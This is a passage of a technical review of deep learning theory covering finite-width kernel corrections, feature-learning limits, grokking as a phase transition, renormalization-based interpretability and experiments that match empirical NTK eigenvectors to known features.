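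For a network with one hidden layer, the preactivation of a neuron on input $a$ at time $t$ is

$$z_a(t) = u_a + \gamma_0 \int_0^t dt' \sum_b X_{ab}\; r_b(t')\; g_b(t') .$$

The first term, $u_a$, is the Gaussian starting value. In the second term, $X_{ab}$ is the scaled inner product of inputs $a$ and $b$, $r_b$ is the remaining error on training example $b$, and $g_b$ measures how strongly the output depends on this neuron. The constant $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. To solve the equations, one guesses the kernels, simulates many neurons, calculates new kernels from them, and repeats until the kernels stop changing.

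The theory needs extra terms for deeper networks because the forward and backward passes use the same weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that treating the passes as independent, as Schoenholz and colleagues did, works at the start of training and for small $\gamma_0$, but fails when features change a lot.

The theory agrees with Yang and Hu's limit when $\gamma_0 = 1$ and has the NTK scaling when $\gamma_0 = 1/\sqrt n$. For small $\gamma_0$, the relative change in the NTK is of order $\gamma_0^2L$. This equals $L/n$ under the NTK scaling, as in the book, and equals Yaida's $\gamma$ when $\gamma_0^2 = n^{s-1}$.

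### Where the expansion fails

One case has an exact solution that shows where an expansion around the initial kernel stops working. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, an initial output of zero, and training inputs of equal length at right angles to one another. Let $|y|$ be the length of the vector of targets. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the hidden layer's kernel grows in only one direction, that of the target vector, and that training multiplies it there by

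$$\sqrt{1 + \gamma_0^2|y|^2} .$$

With $|y| = 2$ and the NTK scaling, the kernel grows by 2% at width 100 and by 0.02% at width 10,000. With $\gamma_0 = 1$ it grows by 124% at both widths.

Write $u = \gamma_0^2|y|^2$ and expand the square root:

$$\sqrt{1+u} = 1 + \frac{u}{2} - \frac{u^2}{8} + \frac{u^3}{16} - \dots$$

At width 100 under the NTK scaling, $u$ is 0.04. The first correction gives 1.02, and the exact value is 1.0198. With $\gamma_0 = 1$, $u$ is 4, and the exact value is 2.24, but the series gives 3 after one correction, 1 after two and 5 after three. Adding terms makes the answer worse because the series converges only for $u$ up to 1.

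With $P$ training examples and targets of $+1$ or $-1$, $|y|^2$ equals $P$, so $u$ is $P/n$ under the NTK scaling. This suggests that even a wide network can fall outside the range where the expansion is valid if it has enough training data. However, the formula assumes that $P$ stays fixed as the width grows, so it is only suggestive when $P$ and the width are similar.

A large change in the kernel need not make preactivations non-Gaussian. In a linear network, each preactivation remains a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it stays Gaussian across neurons however much the kernel grows. In a nonlinear network, $g_b$ contains the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current preactivation, which makes the distribution non-Gaussian. The 1/width theory of training requires the kernel to stay near its initial value, which is a separate condition from preactivations being nearly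 Gaussian.

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their theory with trained networks. For a tanh network with three hidden layers trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the theory predicted the distributions of preactivations before and after training, and its kernels matched the network's almost perfectly at widths of about 500 or more. For a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and $\gamma_0 = 1$, the full theory predicted the course of training accurately, but neither the fixed NTK nor the leading correction to it did.

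The method's main limitation is its computing time, which grows as the cube of the product of the number of training examples and the number of time steps. With 100 examples and 100 steps, the method already works with matrices of 10,000 rows and columns, so training the network usually takes less computation.

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks* (2023) extended the mean-field theory of feature learning to finite width. At width $n$, the average kernel differs from its infinite-width limit by order $1/n$, and an individual network's kernel varies around that average by order $1/\sqrt n$. An expansion in $1/n$ therefore remains possible for networks that learn many features, but it must start from the feature-learning limit instead of the initial kernel. Random variation in a network's predictions also feeds back into its kernels, a complication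 that earlier attempts had overlooked.

### Consistency across widths

If the feature-learning limit describes real networks, networks of different widths should learn similar features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* tested this with maximal-update scaling. The researchers trained convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and trained transformers on the text datasets Wikitext-103 and C4. They compared losses, predictions for individual test examples, kernels, attention patterns and the distributions of preactivations.

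| Task | Width needed for nearly consistent losses | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 128 | one pass |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103 | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are within the range engineers use. Individual predictions and internal kernels also became more alike as the networks grew wider. The researchers did not find the same consistency with the NTK scaling.

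In the last block of a ResNet-18, the preactivations were Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards. Their new shape was nearly the same at every width, whereas a 1/width effect would have shrunk as the network widened. In a transformer trained on Wikitext-103, the preactivations stayed close to Gaussian, but their mean and variance changed. A near-Gaussian description can therefore fit some trained networks, but its parameters must come from training, not from the initial ensemble.

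Late in training on ImageNet and on text, the loss curves of narrow networks separated from those of wider ones. Part of the difference was random variation between initializations, which averaging the outputs of several networks can remove. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. The late losses followed power laws in the width, with exponents that depended on the task and were well away from 1. An expansion in 1/width predicts an exponent of 1 for every task, even if it starts from the feature-learning limit, so it fails here too.

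A possible cause appeared in the eNTKs of the trained ResNets. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but the eigenfunctions did. In narrower networks, more of the target function lay along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, which a network learns slowly.

Training repeatedly on the same data caused larger differences between widths. On a 200,000-image subset of CIFAR-5m, test losses converged but training losses did not, even at the largest widths. When half the labels in a smaller set were wrong, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones.

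The transformer results also depend on how the model is widened. In the consistency experiments, the number of attention heads stayed fixed and each head became wider. Dinan and colleagues instead studied transformers that grow by adding heads of the same width, which the experiments do not cover.

### Adaptive kernels and criticality

A third group of theories replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference and asks which kernels become more probable after a network has seen the data. Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, start from an exact formula for a random network of finite width. The distribution of its outputs on the training inputs is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible kernel $C$:

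$$p(z) = \int dC\; p(C)\; \mathcal N(z;\,0,\,C) .$$

The kernel's variance across networks is of order $1/n$. Training data give more weight to the kernels that best explain the targets, as in Roberts and Yaida's Bayesian calculation.

The ratio of data to width determines how far the kernel moves. The log-probability of the targets is of order $P$, the number of training examples, while $\log p(C)$, which penalizes unusual kernels, is of order $n$, the width. If $P$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, the penalty dominates and the kernel keeps its infinite-width value. If $P$ grows in proportion to $n$, the two terms remain comparable and the kernel adapts even in the limit. An expansion in $1/n$ at fixed $P$ does not describe this second case.

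The most probable kernels satisfy two sets of equations. The first computes each layer's kernel from the previous layer's, much like the recursion for $K$. The second propagates an error signal backwards from the output, where the signal measures the mismatch between the network's kernel and a target kernel made from products of the labels. To leading order, each backward step multiplies the signal for a pair of inputs by $C_W$ times the average of $\sigma'(z_1)\sigma'(z_2)$, the same factor that sets the depth scale in random networks. Away from criticality, the signal decays exponentially with distance from the output, so layers far from the output hardly adapt.

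Fischer and colleagues also found that $p(C)$ is especially wide near the transition between order and chaos, so the data can shift the kernel further. The four-point vertex $V$, which measures how much signal strength varies between networks, illustrates this. In a critical ReLU network with $K = 1$, $V$ reaches 245 in layer 50. If we lower $C_W$ to 1.8 and add biases that keep $K$ at 1, $V$ levels off at about 21. At width 1,000, signal strength in layer 50 varies by about 15% between these networks, compared with about 50% at criticality.

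Criticality therefore affects how much the kernel can change, in addition to keeping signals and gradients from vanishing at the start of training. But a kernel that can change more does not necessarily change in a useful way, and the critical settings do not depend on the task. The equations do not assume that changes are small, but the detailed comparisons with trained networks rely on approximate solutions that do.

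The type of kernel change matters as well as its size. Fischer and colleagues note that in earlier work on deep linear networks, with data growing in proportion to width, the kernel changed only by an overall factor. This rescaling preserves the eigenfunctions and the ratios between eigenvalues, so kernel regression without a ridge parameter makes the same predictions before and after. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear network, by contrast, the kernel grows only in the direction of the target, so inputs with similar targets become more alike. A single measure of how much a kernel has changed cannot distinguish these two cases, and only the second makes the representation more specific to the task.

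### Grokking as a phase transition

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that the preactivations change at this point in a way that no small correction to a Gaussian can describe.

Their first model is a network with one hidden layer that learns from a teacher. The target depends on the input only through its component along a teacher direction $w^*$, and is the sum of a linear term and a small cubic one. For each hidden neuron, they follow the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ between its weight vector $w$ and $w^*$. Once training with noise has brought the weights to equilibrium, the probability of an overlap is proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where $d$ is the number of input components. When $d$ is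 large, almost all neurons have overlaps close to where $S$ is lowest. With $d = 1{,}000$, if $S$ is 0.01 lower at one overlap than at another, the first is about 22,000 times as likely.

With little data, $S$ has a single minimum, at $\Phi = 0$. The weights are then Gaussian, and their covariance gradually stretches along the teacher direction, so the network already learns something about the target. With more data, $S$ develops two other minima near $\Phi = 1$ and $\Phi = -1$, which eventually become as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then specialize in the teacher direction while the rest remain near zero, and the preactivations follow a mixture of Gaussians. With still more data, all the neurons specialize.

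Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed phase to water droplets forming in vapour. As droplets form, the pressure falls, which stops the rest of the vapour from condensing at once. Similarly, each neuron that specializes reduces the network's error, so other neurons gain less by specializing.

The transition depends on a single combination of settings,

$$u = \frac{P^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\, d\, n},$$

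where $\sigma^2$ is the noise and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the output weights. For a cubic term of strength $-0.3$, it happens at $u \approx 30.2$. Doubling the number of examples multiplies $u$ by four, while doubling the width alone halves it.

An expansion around a Gaussian centred at $\Phi = 0$ cannot predict this transition, because it describes the shape of $S$ only near zero. The minimum there still exists at the transition, and the new minima appear some distance away. The fourth cumulant, $\langle\Phi^4\rangle - 3\langle\Phi^2\rangle^2$, is not a reliable sign of the transition either. Suppose a third of the neurons are split evenly between overlaps of $1$ and $-1$, and the rest have zero overlap. The averages of $\Phi^2$ and $\Phi^4$ are then both $1/3$, so the fourth cumulant is exactly zero, as for a Gaussian, even though the distribution has three separate peaks.

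At initialization, a random network's preactivations also follow a mixture of Gaussians, but the mixture's components are all centred at zero and differ only slightly in variance. A small quartic correction is therefore enough there, but it fails in the mixed phase.

The second model adds two numbers modulo a prime, a standard task in research on grokking. It has the same three phases, and Rubin and colleagues calculated the position of the transition exactly. In both models the theory identifies the features that neurons acquire, which the layer recursions do not. But applying the theory requires a suitable quantity to track, and in the first model the researchers knew the teacher direction because they had chosen it. With photographs or text, researchers would have to find the relevant directions first.

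Rubin and colleagues' theory of grokking describes networks at equilibrium as the amount of data, noise or width varies. It does not describe the sudden improvement during training that gave grokking its name. Its main approximation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues therefore checked with finite datasets that the same changes in features accompany such a gap.

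Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) contrasts the first-order account with work that explains grokking as slow, glass-like relaxation without a transition. It proposes to vary the size of the system, measure a property of the representation, and rule out a smooth change before testing the order of the transition. Adding terms to a perturbative expansion might be enough to describe a smooth change, but a first-order transition requires a calculation that includes the distant minima from the start.

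## What ensemble statistics can say about one model's features

Many researchers have tried to understand trained models by studying single neurons, but nothing in training guarantees that a property such as "has whiskers" will correspond to one neuron. The 1/width theory of training describes a trained network as a regression model built from effective features, so these features may be more natural units to study than neurons.

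A broader case for the theory rests on an analogy with software. An architecture and its learning algorithm are like a programming language, and training on a particular dataset is like writing a program in it. Most interpretability research studies individual programs, while finite-width theory studies the language, because its formulas cover a whole class of networks before anyone chooses the data. If researchers knew which functions an architecture learns easily, they would have a better idea of what to look for in a trained model. But this would not be enough to determine what a particular model had learned, just as knowing a programming language is not enough to determine what a given program does.

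Researchers could search for the images that most strongly activate an effective feature, as they already do for neurons. But a network has as many effective features as weights, so they would have to start with a very small model or find a way to choose a few useful combinations.

It is also unclear how circuits appear in this description. A circuit is a group of connected parts that compute something together, such as edge detectors that feed a whisker detector, which in turn feeds a cat detector. A regression model has no such hierarchy, since it simply adds up its features. Still, some of the structure survives. For the weight that connects neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer, the feature is

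$$\phi_{ij}(x) = \sigma(z_j(x))\,\frac{\partial z_{\text{out}}(x)}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_{\text{out}}$ is the network's output. If neuron $j$ detects whiskers and neuron $i$ detects cats, this feature is large for images that contain whiskers and whose output depends strongly on the cat detector. It thus describes one connection in a circuit. The full list of features does not show directly how the connections fit together.

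### Why an average favours no neuron

The rotational symmetry of a random layer limits what any theory of random networks can add to this, and the layer equation shows why. Write the preactivations of a layer as a vector $z'$, and those of the layer below as $z$:

$$z'(x) = b + W\sigma(z(x)).$$

Now rotate the axes of the new layer with a matrix $R$. The result is

$$Rz'(x) = Rb + (RW)\,\sigma(z(x)).$$

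Each column of $W$ contains $n$ independent Gaussian weights with equal variance. Its probability density depends only on the sum of their squares, which is the column's squared length, and a rotation preserves length. The same is true of the biases, so the rotated weights and biases are as probable as the original ones. Therefore, for every random network with preactivations $z'(x)$, there is an equally probable one with preactivations $Rz'(x)$ for every input $x$.

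This argument works at any width and depth, so finite-width corrections cannot get around it. The four-point vertex $V$, for example, gives a single neuron a fourth cumulant of $3V/n$. For a mixture of neurons $\sum_i u_i z_i$ with $\sum_i u_i^2 = 1$, the cumulant is

$$\frac{3V}{n}\Big(\sum_i u_i^2\Big)^2 = \frac{3V}{n}.$$

Non-Gaussianity is the same in every direction, and so are the higher cumulants. If a trained model has a "whisker" direction, no statistic of the initial preactivations identifies it.

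The activation function breaks part of this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, though the neurons are still interchangeable. For any given input, a ReLU neuron outputs zero in half of all random networks, while an equal mixture of two ReLU neurons is zero in only a quarter. The neurons' axes are therefore special directions in activation space, as is the direction that weights every neuron equally. In a layer of 100 ReLU neurons with $K = 1$, the average activity along that equal-weight direction is about 4, compared with 0.4 for a single neuron, but it only measures the layer's total activity.

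The neurons in a layer remain interchangeable after training. Suppose we swap neurons 17 and 203 before training by exchanging their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. The network's output and loss stay the same for every input, and the two neurons' gradients are swapped. Each training step therefore makes the same changes as before, with the two neurons' roles exchanged. Since the two starting points are equally probable, the two trained networks are as well. If exactly one neuron in a layer of 1,000 becomes a whisker detector, then over random seeds each neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that detector.

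Averages over trained networks can still show how many neurons specialize, or whether features line up with single neurons more often than chance would predict. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that infinite-width theories usually track the population of neurons as a whole and ignore what each neuron does. For example, Rubin and colleagues' theory of grokking predicts when some neurons specialize in the teacher direction, but not which ones. One could also average over "the neuron that responds most to whiskers" in each network, but this requires knowing in advance that whiskers are worth looking for.

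### Features as functions over inputs

A natural reply is that features need not be directions. Similarities between inputs survive any rotation of a layer, because

$$\big(Rz(x_1)\big)\cdot\big(Rz(x_2)\big) = z(x_1)\cdot z(x_2).$$

We can therefore define features as functions over inputs, using the eigenfunctions of a kernel, without referring to any neuron or direction. For example, a kernel over two images of cats and two of cars might give each image similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with the other image of the same kind and 0.2 with images of the other kind. One eigenfunction is the same for all four images and has eigenvalue 2.2. The next, with eigenvalue 1.4, is positive for cats and negative for cars, so it distinguishes the two kinds. The last two both have eigenvalue 0.2. One separates the two cat images, and the other separates the two car images.

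The reply is correct, but it helps less with random networks than it seems to. In a multilayer perceptron with Gaussian weights, the average kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way changes neither, so the kernel stays the same. A person could no longer see the cats, but the kernel's eigenfunctions would give each photograph the same value as before. At initialization the kernel compares photographs pixel by pixel and treats whiskers like any other pixels. A convolutional architecture does better because its design treats neighbouring pixels as related.

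Training can add the missing information. Suppose the whisker detector has an activation of 10 for images with whiskers and 0 for others. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, it adds $10^2/1{,}000 = 0.1$ to the product of activations, averaged over neurons, for any two images with whiskers. The contribution is the same whether the detector is neuron 17 or neuron 203, so averaging over seeds preserves it.

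We can use ensemble statistics to infer one model's features only if different networks learn the same functions. Simon and colleagues review evidence that trained networks with different random initializations, widths and architectures often have similar representations, and sometimes even similar individual neurons. However, they note that the apparent agreement depends on the similarity measure, and that nobody knows how widely it holds.

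Averaging can hide differences between networks even when they all solve the task in the same general way. Networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime often represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. For the prime 113, there are 56 possible frequencies. Multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero constant turns a correct sum into another correct sum, but changes one frequency into another. Every frequency is therefore equally likely if each number has independent random starting weights and the training examples are chosen at random. If each network used five frequencies, any particular one would appear in about 9% of networks. The average would show that networks use waves, but we would have to inspect a particular network to find out which frequencies it uses.

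Even with the kernel of one trained network, the eigenfunctions may not be the functions we want. Let $a(x)$ measure whiskers and $b(x)$ measure tails, and suppose the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = a(x)a(x') + b(x)b(x').$$

If the two features are equally strong and often occur together, the eigenfunctions are $a+b$ and $a-b$. The model has a whisker detector and a tail detector, but the eigenfunctions measure "whiskers plus tails" and "whiskers minus tails". This happens because eigenfunctions must be uncorrelated over the data, while features that people recognize often overlap.

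A kernel of activations also shows only which distinctions a layer makes, and later layers may not use all of them. The neural tangent kernel is more informative because it includes how sensitive the output is to each parameter. Confirming that the model relies on a feature would still require changing that feature inside the model and observing the output.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization to study individual trained models, in a programme they call scale-aware interpretability. They are motivated partly by problems with sparse autoencoders, which describe each pattern of activity in a model as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A small dictionary may contain a single "scientist" feature, while a larger one may have separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Different training runs can also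 produce different dictionaries, and the method gives no bound on how much the details it omits could affect the model's behaviour.

The proposed approach would match the tool's resolution to the finest distinctions the model has learned, for example by adjusting dictionary size. Greenspan and colleagues separate "implicit" renormalization, which is whatever summarizing the network does during training and use, from "explicit" renormalization, in which researchers simplify a trained network. An explicit method is faithful only if it follows the implicit renormalization. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks satisfy the strict conditions of a renormalizable theory in physics.

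They relate Roberts and Yaida's book to renormalization in three ways:

| What changes | What it describes | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| The eigenvalue cutoff in one trained model's kernel | Coarser or finer approximations to the learned function | Finding the features that matter at a given resolution |
| Hyperparameters such as width, depth and initial scale | Which models train with nearly fixed features | Predicting the type of training |
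| The layer number in a random network | How signals and similarities change with depth | Choosing initial variances |

The book develops the layer-by-layer version. Greenspan and colleagues judge that it guides the choice of hyperparameters so that gradients neither vanish nor explode. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a reassessment by a former pessimist about the field, credits a tradition that includes work on signal propagation with making falsifiable predictions that have been confirmed in practice. But choosing good initial variances does not reveal what a model has learned. The eigenvalue cutoff is more relevant to features.

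The most ambitious part of the programme is to bound how much the discarded details can affect a model's behaviour. Researchers would choose a behaviour to monitor and a tolerance $\epsilon$, then try to show that, with the retained features fixed, no change in the discarded ones can alter the behaviour by more than $\epsilon$. In a model with this property, a dangerous behaviour could not arise from details that the summary leaves out.

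Dropping eigenfunctions with small coefficients does not give such a guarantee. Write the learned function as $f(x) = \sum_k c_k\phi_k(x)$, where the eigenfunctions are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1 over the data. If we keep the first $m$, the mean squared error is

$$\sum_{k>m} c_k^2 .$$

The mean squared error is an average over inputs, so it can hide large errors on rare ones. Suppose the output normally has size 1, and the discarded part is 10 on one input in a million and zero on all others. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, a root-mean-square error of 1%, but the summary is wrong on the rare input. A mean squared error of 0.0001 guarantees only that errors larger than 1 affect at most one input in 10,000. For a model that answers a million requests a day, that could mean 100 serious errors daily.

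Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable, though they would prefer a strict one. They also warn about what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They describe a toy model, meant to show how features combine across scales, and a general tool for real models, but leave developing both to future work.

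Commenters raised several objections to *Renormalization Redux*, a 2025 post that presents similar ideas to AI safety researchers. One commenter, a field theorist, asked what the regulator was. In physics, a regulator is a rule that makes a calculation finite, such as ignoring all momenta above some limit. Renormalization then adjusts the theory's constants so that its predictions don't depend on that limit. The reply was that applying one layer of a network to a probability distribution plays the role of coarse-graining in Roberts and Yaida's theory, and that the ratio of depth to width and a cutoff on the data are possible scales, though how they relate is an open question. The objection still has force, because coarse-graining removes fine detail, and passing through a layer need not remove any from the input.

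Another commenter imagined having chemical data for every small volume of a tiger, and asked whether a statistical theory that might describe the tiger's overall thermodynamics could also discover that some cells form muscle and others form nerves. The worry is that the theory assumes a trained network stays almost as uniform as it was before training. The post's authors replied that they do not want to assume uniformity, and that neither of them thinks real AI systems are in the nearly Gaussian regime. Gaussian models can capture only correlations in the data, and the authors consider it an accident that such models can learn MNIST.

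Some researchers hope to explain a model's behaviour with a few specific circuits and treat the rest of the network statistically. Physicists can study an impurity in a metal in a similar way, treating the nearest few impurities individually and all the distant ones as noise. The researchers suggest starting with the part of a model that an existing interpretation fails to explain, and modelling that part as nearly Gaussian. This seems a sensible use of the theory, but they would still have to find the circuits by inspecting the model.

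A third objection was that nothing inside a network determines which details matter. Keeping whatever affects the model's next word would retain too much, because a digression that changes many words may still be unimportant if the model then returns to the subject. In a later proposal by Greenspan and colleagues, researchers specify the behaviour and the acceptable error in advance. This makes the problem well defined, but the objection still holds, since people must decide what matters before the method can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

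### A claimed equivalence between training and renormalization

Gong and Xia (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*. They present a theorem that training a fully connected network is equivalent to applying the renormalization group to its data, and conclude that this equivalence explains why networks extract the main features. If correct, the result would link renormalization to trained networks without relying on a random ensemble at initialization.

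The theorem concerns inputs $x$ with $N$ components and the probability density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\theta_r\,|x|^{2r}\Big),$$

where the $\theta_r$ are positive constants and $Z$, the partition function, makes the total probability equal to 1. The density depends only on the length of $x$, so all directions are equivalent. Such data have no edges, whiskers or classes. The constants $\theta_r$ describe only how the lengths are distributed.

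Gong and Xia describe the layer before the output with a similar formula that has its own parameters, $\tilde\theta_r$, which change during training. By the theorem, these parameters converge to $\theta_r^*$, the fixed-point values that renormalization gives for the data.

The renormalization step removes no detail. Gong and Xia say they cannot coarse-grain continuous data the way spins are grouped into blocks, so they use a change of scale. In the limit, it multiplies each $\theta_r$ by $s^r$ for a single number $s$, which is equivalent to measuring the inputs in different units. They also require the partition function to stay the same, but the change of units multiplies it by $s^{-N/2}$. Therefore $s$ must be 1, and the fixed-point values are the original $\theta_r$.

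One of the theorem's assumptions leads to the same conclusion. Gong and Xia assume that all the connected correlation functions of the feature layer are the same before and after training. Together these functions determine the probability distribution, and the distribution determines its parameters, so the assumption already implies that the parameters have the same values after training as before.

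Another problem is that the proof uses an auxiliary function of training time that already contains the values $\theta_r^*$. When there is only one parameter, putting a different positive number into that function would make $\tilde\theta$ converge to that number instead. When there are several, the proof shows that a weighted sum of them converges and concludes that each one does, but two parameters could oscillate in opposite directions while their weighted sum stayed constant.

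Gong and Xia also assume that the fixed points exist, that the best set of weights is unique, and that training reaches it by simulated annealing, a method that adds gradually decreasing noise. Their loss function penalizes distance from these best weights, which an engineer would not know in advance. The paper reports no experiments.

Gong and Xia's conclusion does not depend on the network's structure, which is a reason for doubt, although they see it as a way to extend the conclusion to other architectures. The limiting values do not depend on the training target either, so a network that separates dogs from cats and one that separates day from night would have the same "macroscopic features". The theorem does not explain how a trained network comes to represent anything specific to its task.

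### Learning mechanics beside interpretability

Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for an emerging mathematical theory of training that would predict aggregate quantities such as losses, the statistics of hidden representations and the effects of hyperparameters. Mechanistic interpretability instead looks for particular features and circuits in trained models. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and they expect each to need the other.

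They explain the division by pointing out that nobody can write down a formula that separates dogs from cats using pixel values, which is why engineers train networks to do it. We are therefore unlikely to learn what a feature means from a mathematical theory alone. In an interview in Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon likewise describes the theory as further from semantics than interpretability is, and closer to training and the choice of hyperparameters.

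The theory could still test the assumptions behind interpretability research. Simon and colleagues list four:

- Features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Features and circuits occupy identifiable parts of a model.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones.

A theory could predict when training on a certain kind of data would produce these properties. That would help a researcher choose a tool, even if the theory could not predict what the tool would find in a particular model.

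In some cases theory describes features more directly. For the first-layer weights $W$ of a trained network, the matrix $W^{\mathsf T}W$ shows how strongly the layer responds to different input directions. Applying a rotation $R$ to the neurons does not change this matrix, because $(RW)^{\mathsf T}RW = W^{\mathsf T}W$. The neural feature ansatz, an empirical rule, relates the matrix to the output's sensitivity to changes in each input direction. Simon and colleagues describe the rule as inexact but often strikingly accurate for the most important directions, and say that theorists can only partly explain it. The rule applies to individual networks, but it requires measurements from the trained network and does not explain what the directions mean.

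Interpretability also gives theorists specific things to explain. By inspecting trained models, researchers found the waves used in modular addition and "induction heads", which are attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Theorists have since studied simplified models in which such mechanisms develop, to explain why training produces them.

Theorists and interpretability researchers do not yet share a precise definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. Theorists agree that feature learning requires, at minimum, that hidden activations change from their initial values during training. This requirement is much weaker than what interpretability researchers usually want, since doubling every activation in a layer would satisfy it.

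## Experiments that compare kernel eigenvectors with known features

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests whether the eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) correspond to features, using networks whose features are already known. Two are small networks that add numbers modulo a prime, and the third is a small language model. The eigenvectors often match the known features closely, but one of the best matches appears before the network has learned anything.

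Finite-width theory predicts a network's kernel before training from the architecture, the initial variances and the inputs. Lin measures the kernel of one trained network, the eNTK, by computing the network's gradients. This works even if the network is not wide or its kernel has moved far from the initial one, and Lin stresses that the networks in these tests are not in the lazy regime. Lin uses the theory only to choose what to measure, calling the work a "theoretically-motivated" empirical study and describing the step beyond the lazy regime as speculation. Good results would therefore support the eNTK as a tool but would not confirm the 1/width expansion.

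### Regression with the trained kernel

Lin starts from a conjecture called the empirical NTK hypothesis. It says that kernel regression with the trained network's own kernel approximately reproduces the function that the network learned. In the lazy regime this is true because the kernel never changes. In general, for a network that starts with zero output and trains in very small steps on squared error, the final output is

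$$z(x) = \int_0^\infty dt\,\sum_a H_t(x,x_a)\,r_a(t),$$

where $H_t$ is the NTK at time $t$ and $r_a$ is the remaining error on training example $a$. Every kernel along the way contributes, so the result need not be a combination of final kernel values, as *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) points out.

The final kernel still gives the exact answer if training changes only the kernel's overall size, because a common factor cancels in kernel regression. It also works well if the kernel reaches its final shape while the errors are still large, which Atanasov and colleagues (2021) called silent alignment. For small, steady changes, however, the average of the initial and trained kernels works better, according to Roberts and Yaida's formulas.

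Several experiments support the hypothesis in particular cases. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) describes experiments in which Fort and colleagues (2020) stopped training at different points and continued with a linear approximation of the network, using the kernel from that point. The kernel was better than the initial one after a few passes through the data, and it improved more slowly with further training. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* reports that regression with the final kernel often models a network's predictions well, both in the task it studies and in earlier work.

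In the materials science paper *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), a network predicted critical temperatures with an error of 2.11 kelvin, compared with 2.24 kelvin for regression with its trained kernel and 21.7 kelvin for regression with its untrained kernel. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) argues that the trained kernel can replace the network entirely. Lin's post about the project, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, cites Malladi and colleagues (2022), who found that regression with a pretrained language model's kernel tracked the results of fine-tuning on some tasks.

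By contrast, in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the kernel that theory predicts. Adding a layer changed the network's errors and the kernel method's errors in different ways. This is evidence against using the predicted kernel for ordinary networks, but they did not test the measured kernel.

Even a good trained kernel can give different predictions from its network. In Long's experiments, support vector machines that used trained kernels made fewer test errors than the networks themselves for much of training. A kernel can therefore contain useful distinctions that the network's output does not yet reflect.

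### From an eigenvector to a feature

For a network with one output and $N$ inputs, an eigenvector of the eNTK is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each input. In the earlier example with two cats and two cars, the eigenvector that separates cats from cars is $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. To compare an eigenvector with a known feature, Lin lists the feature's activity on the same inputs, scales both lists to unit norm and takes their inner product. An inner product with absolute value 1 is a perfect match. A network with several outputs has a kernel entry for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs, so Lin either studies one output at a time or stacks the outputs into one long list.

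Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix freely, so it is often better to compare a whole block of them with a whole family of features. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors in the block and $f_j$ are the features in the family, all of length 1 and at right angles within each group, the overlap is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\,(u_i\cdot f_j)^2 .$$

It equals the number of features in the family if the block contains them all, and zero if it contains none of them.

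The full kernel is often too large to store. Lin's language-model test has 1,024 inputs and 262,144 outputs, so the kernel would have about $7\times10^{16}$ entries. But the kernel equals $JJ^{\mathsf T}$, where $J$ is the matrix of gradients, with one row for each input-output pair and one column for each weight. We can therefore multiply the kernel by a vector $v$ by computing $J^{\mathsf T}v$ and then applying $J$ to the result, without writing out the kernel.

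Lanczos iteration needs only such products. It starts from a random list, multiplies it repeatedly by the kernel, and approximates eigenvectors with combinations of the results. Each multiplication amplifies the components with large eigenvalues relative to the others. In the cats-and-cars kernel, where the two largest eigenvalues are 2.2 and 1.4, ten multiplications increase the first component about 92-fold relative to the second. For the language model, Lin also replaces the 262,144 outputs with the 640 internal numbers from which the model computes them.

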